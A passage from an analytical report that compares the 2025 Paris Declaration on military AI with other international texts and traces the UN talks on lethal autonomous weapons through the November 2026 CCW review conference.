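France is the only Paris supporter whose position on the other texts is clear, but the overlap among the rest is probably large. Most of the Paris supporters are European, and so are about two-thirds of the states on the Spanish list. CNAS found that more than half of the states behind the US Political Declaration were European too. However, the other initiatives have much wider support outside Europe. The endorsers of *Pathways to Action* include Chile, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and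 Singapore.

### Whether the Paris promise is new

The strongest argument for the Paris Declaration is that its signatories named something they would not do. The ten American measures describe what states "should" do to develop and use AI well, and *Pathways to Action* consists mostly of invitations. Neither excludes a type of conventional weapon. The closest precedent is the nuclear clause agreed in Seoul, which implies that no AI system may decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon. The Paris signatories applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons in general, but their condition is much weaker because it requires only that human control not be completely absent.

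The difference can matter in practice, as in the earlier example of a loitering munition that nobody can recall and that extends its own search from farmland to a distant village. The Paris promise forbids its use, at least on the stricter interpretation. Under the US Political Declaration, a government could try to defend it by arguing that officials had reviewed it, engineers had tested it, and searching a wide area for enemy guns was a well-defined use. The munition would also need safeguards against failure, but the US declaration gives the means to switch a system off only as an example. Steene and Jenks also count the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets as safeguards. The US measures leave room for the government's argument, though it might well fail, especially if the munition could not tell a village from a battlefield.

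The charge of repetition is much stronger against the broader Paris commitment that humans remain responsible for military AI. France had endorsed accountability within a human chain of command 15 months earlier, when it joined the US Political Declaration, which has ten measures to support the principle. States that joined both declarations took on little or nothing new with this part of the Paris text. *Pathways to Action* later addressed the same subject in more detail, including documentation and investigations to help establish who was responsible.

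The totals overstate the gap in support, because the higher figures for the US Political Declaration and the first two REAIM texts date from before the US administration changed in January 2025. *Pathways to Action* is the fairer comparison, since it also lacked American backing. It started with 35 supporting states, compared with 26 for the Paris Declaration.

The Paris Declaration has the fewest follow-up arrangements of the three. Its signatories did not set up working groups like those planned under the US Political Declaration, and they have no regular summits like REAIM's, where governments can revise a text and ask each other what they have done about it. But the US arrangements depend on an administration that may have little interest in running them, and each REAIM summit needs a new host. The Paris signatories can keep a promise not to use a certain weapon without holding meetings,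 but they then have no obvious occasion to settle what "completely outside human control" means.

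## Its place in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

When France published the Paris Declaration, governments had already been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva for about a decade. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. France wants any binding rules to come from that forum, and the declaration takes much of its vocabulary from it.

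### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW is a framework treaty whose parties restrict particular kinds of weapon by adding protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The precedent usually cited for LAWS is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

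The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any government among them can block a protocol, even though it would never have to join. It may still have a reason to block one, since a ban with a hundred members would make the weapon embarrassing to own and harder to sell. India told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

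In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that armed forces should operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control. Much of the wording in both Paris commitments echoes these principles.

A group of governmental experts (GGE) does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and a later meeting report repeated this mandate (CCW, 2025). The mandate's last four words let diplomats draft the content of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, complained that states had shut civil society out of the discussion of this mandate.

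The GGE met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that no part of it has reached consensus until all of it has. Any delegation could therefore reopen a paragraph the others thought was finished, and some did in September 2026.

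### Which tier the Paris promise belongs to

Most proposals in Geneva follow a "two-tier" approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In a CCW working paper, France (2024) put fully autonomous lethal weapons in the first tier and said that other weapons with autonomous functions did not need to be banned.

The Paris promise resembles a first-tier rule, though it is not a legal prohibition. It covers weapons "completely outside human control", which are almost the same weapons that the French working paper describes as acting outside any form of human subordination. But the signatories left out the paper's broader test of whether armed forces can use a weapon in accordance with humanitarian law. The promise therefore does not cover a weapon that an operator can switch off but that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, although existing law would forbid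 using it among civilians.

The second tier is almost entirely missing from the Paris Declaration. Under the elements that the GGE eventually agreed, states should limit the types of target and the duration, geographical area and scale of an operation. They should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and automation bias. These are the limits that matter for a munition that has lost its radio link, and none of them appears in the Paris commitments. The declaration's broader promise that humans remain responsible for military AI overlaps with the second tier only on accountability.

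The Red Cross would make the first tier much larger. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, as well as those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, but not a farmhouse that soldiers are using. A drone that hunts individual soldiers while an operator watches, ready to abort, would satisfy the Paris Declaration's commitment to human control but violate the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

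### The Geneva formula on human control

The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint reported that it was meant to ensure that systems able to attack without human intervention comply with humanitarian law. The phrase is vague, but it sets a better test than the Paris wording. The operator watching thirty munitions in the earlier example has some control, but whether it is appropriate depends on where the munitions are, what targets they are searching for and how long the operator has to react. France and ten other European states addressed the subject in a joint working paper on the human element in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

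Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross say humanitarian law already requires human control of weapons, but the United States disagrees. If Austria is right, an army that uses a weapon nobody controls is breaking the law today, and the Paris promise repeats part of an existing duty. On the American view, an attack's legality depends on whether it respects distinction, proportionality and precaution, however much or little a human controls the weapon. The Paris promise would therefore add a limit, though only a political one.

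States that agree on the words still disagree about what they require. On the GGE's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards. Austria could accept that sentence, because it thinks the standard is already in the law. Türkiye evidently meant it as a restriction, since it added that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct control and that the group's work should not lead to a treaty. Endorsing human control in principle commits a government to very little, since even Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, provided each state could choose its form.

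### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The elements in the report specify which weapons they cover much more exactly than the Paris Declaration does. In den Bosch explained that the description of LAWS was based on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to define LAWS by purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a munition from the description by calling autonomous attack a back-up mode.

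The description excludes attacks in which people choose the specific targets and the timing. The targets can be a specific group, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified that group themselves. For example, the description excludes a strike on a particular column of tanks if an officer picked out the column and set the time. A weapon sent to find "tanks" is still a LAWS, because the officer has chosen only a category of target.

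The paragraphs on control were weakened on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency. Drawing on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, the newspaper reported that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed, including requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. They also had references to ethics removed. The changes were made in a closed meeting, after civil society observers had left. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

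Other delegations' statements support the main part of this account. A week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. The United States, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control as a critical advance.

France was fairly satisfied and told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach and contained clear prohibitions. The Red Cross judged that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of law. The Red Cross seems closer to the truth, since France's own list of missing items included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its mission. Those limits are central to French doctrine and would have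 covered the munition in the earlier example that extends its own search to a village.

### Who was ready to negotiate

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) later submitted it as a working paper, with the full list of states. The list includes France, Germany, Italy and Spain, as well as Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and 19 other states from outside Europe.

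The overlap with the Paris Declaration is probably substantial but far from complete. Twenty of the 42 states are European, 15 of them in the EU. Because most Paris supporters are European, many of the 20 have probably joined both, but France is the only certain case. The same holds for the eleven European states that wrote the paper on the human element. The EU members missing from the 42 include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, the five that also stayed off the REAIM list in 2026. The Netherlands is also missing, presumably because it was chairing the group. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on this basis.

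The majority is much larger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which is probably not a Paris supporter, voted against it after voting for the corresponding resolution in 2024. Only 13 states voted no or abstained, so most Paris supporters almost certainly voted yes.

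In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

A second Assembly resolution of December 2025 dealt with military AI in general and passed by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. This track suits the broader Paris commitment better because it can cover decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks on weapons leave aside. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI mentions the Paris Declaration, which brings the text to the attention of every member state but does not make it a UN position. Member states planned informal exchanges on military AI for June 2026.

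### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ended with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the September report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. The governments' proposals differed widely.

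| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

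The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding text at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year replied, in effect, that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating rather than repeat the same discussions.

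Procedure took up the start of the week. Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the European Union and other observer organisations speaking. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, and the conference never formally adopted one. Support for a treaty was nonetheless broad. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count at the mid-point.

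*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan for a protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the draft's wording changed to "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" as well.

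At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the talks ended just before five.

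Russia made the final objections, but the United States had opposed a mandate for a binding treaty throughout and got most of what it wanted. The conference endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to turn them into an instrument by consensus. In 2028 the group must recommend whether the parties should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol. This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements, but the consensus rule will again let any opponent block agreement in 2028.

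France's position is less clear. In September it said that the new mandate could be for negotiating a future instrument, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* lists France, Germany and the United Kingdom with the United States among states that "resisted being bound". That is a very short digest of the Guardian's story, and it fits poorly with the statement France and Germany joined in 2025. France may have wanted negotiations but been reluctant to commit in advance to a binding result. It was less insistent than Austria, which told the same September meeting that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing.

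France did not mention the Paris Declaration in that September speech, and neither Løvold nor 日本時事新聞 reports anyone citing it at the conference. Some 30 governments had already promised in it not to use the weapons that France wanted in the first tier, so it would have been easy to cite. But the November dispute was over whether to negotiate law at all, and a non-binding promise did little to help those who wanted to negotiate. The American delegation could even have used it as an example of what states can do without a treaty.

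Switzerland had chaired the conference, and its foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, but was somewhat encouraged by the size of the majority. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the issue at the UN Security Council on 24 November, where the ICRC (2026) argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk, because armies were already deploying the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

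### Do texts made outside the UN help?

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Many governments had warned against this in September. South Korea said that scattered work on norms would undermine the overall effort, India opposed parallel sets of rules, and South Africa cautioned against moving the discussions elsewhere. Russia called other forums counterproductive. Their motives differed. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in Geneva, while Russia was defending the forum where it has a veto.

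These speakers were more concerned about rival negotiations than political declarations, but their worry also applies to the Paris Declaration. A government that has signed it can tell its parliament that it has already acted on autonomous weapons. It could also treat "completely outside human control" as the agreed limit and resist anything stricter. France, which joined the call for negotiations seven months after the summit, shows little sign of this, but one country is limited evidence.

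Defenders of such declarations reply that these texts build shared language that negotiators can later put into law. The phrase about a responsible chain of command was already in the guiding principles of 2019, and it recurs in the US Political Declaration, the Paris promise and, in similar words, the GGE's elements of 2026. So the Paris signatories borrowed this language from Geneva, and negotiators there have not visibly taken up the most distinctive part of the Paris text, the promise not to authorise a type of weapon.

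France has warned against duplication. In 2024 it told the UN that work should continue within the CCW and might result in an additional protocol. France can fairly say that the Paris Declaration is consistent with this position, because the declaration has no meetings, secretariat or drafting group and so hardly competes with the GGE.

A treaty negotiated elsewhere would be a real competitor. It could pass without Russian or American consent, but its members would be bound by limits that Russia had not accepted. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia, and they are unlikely to be eager to join another weapons ban.
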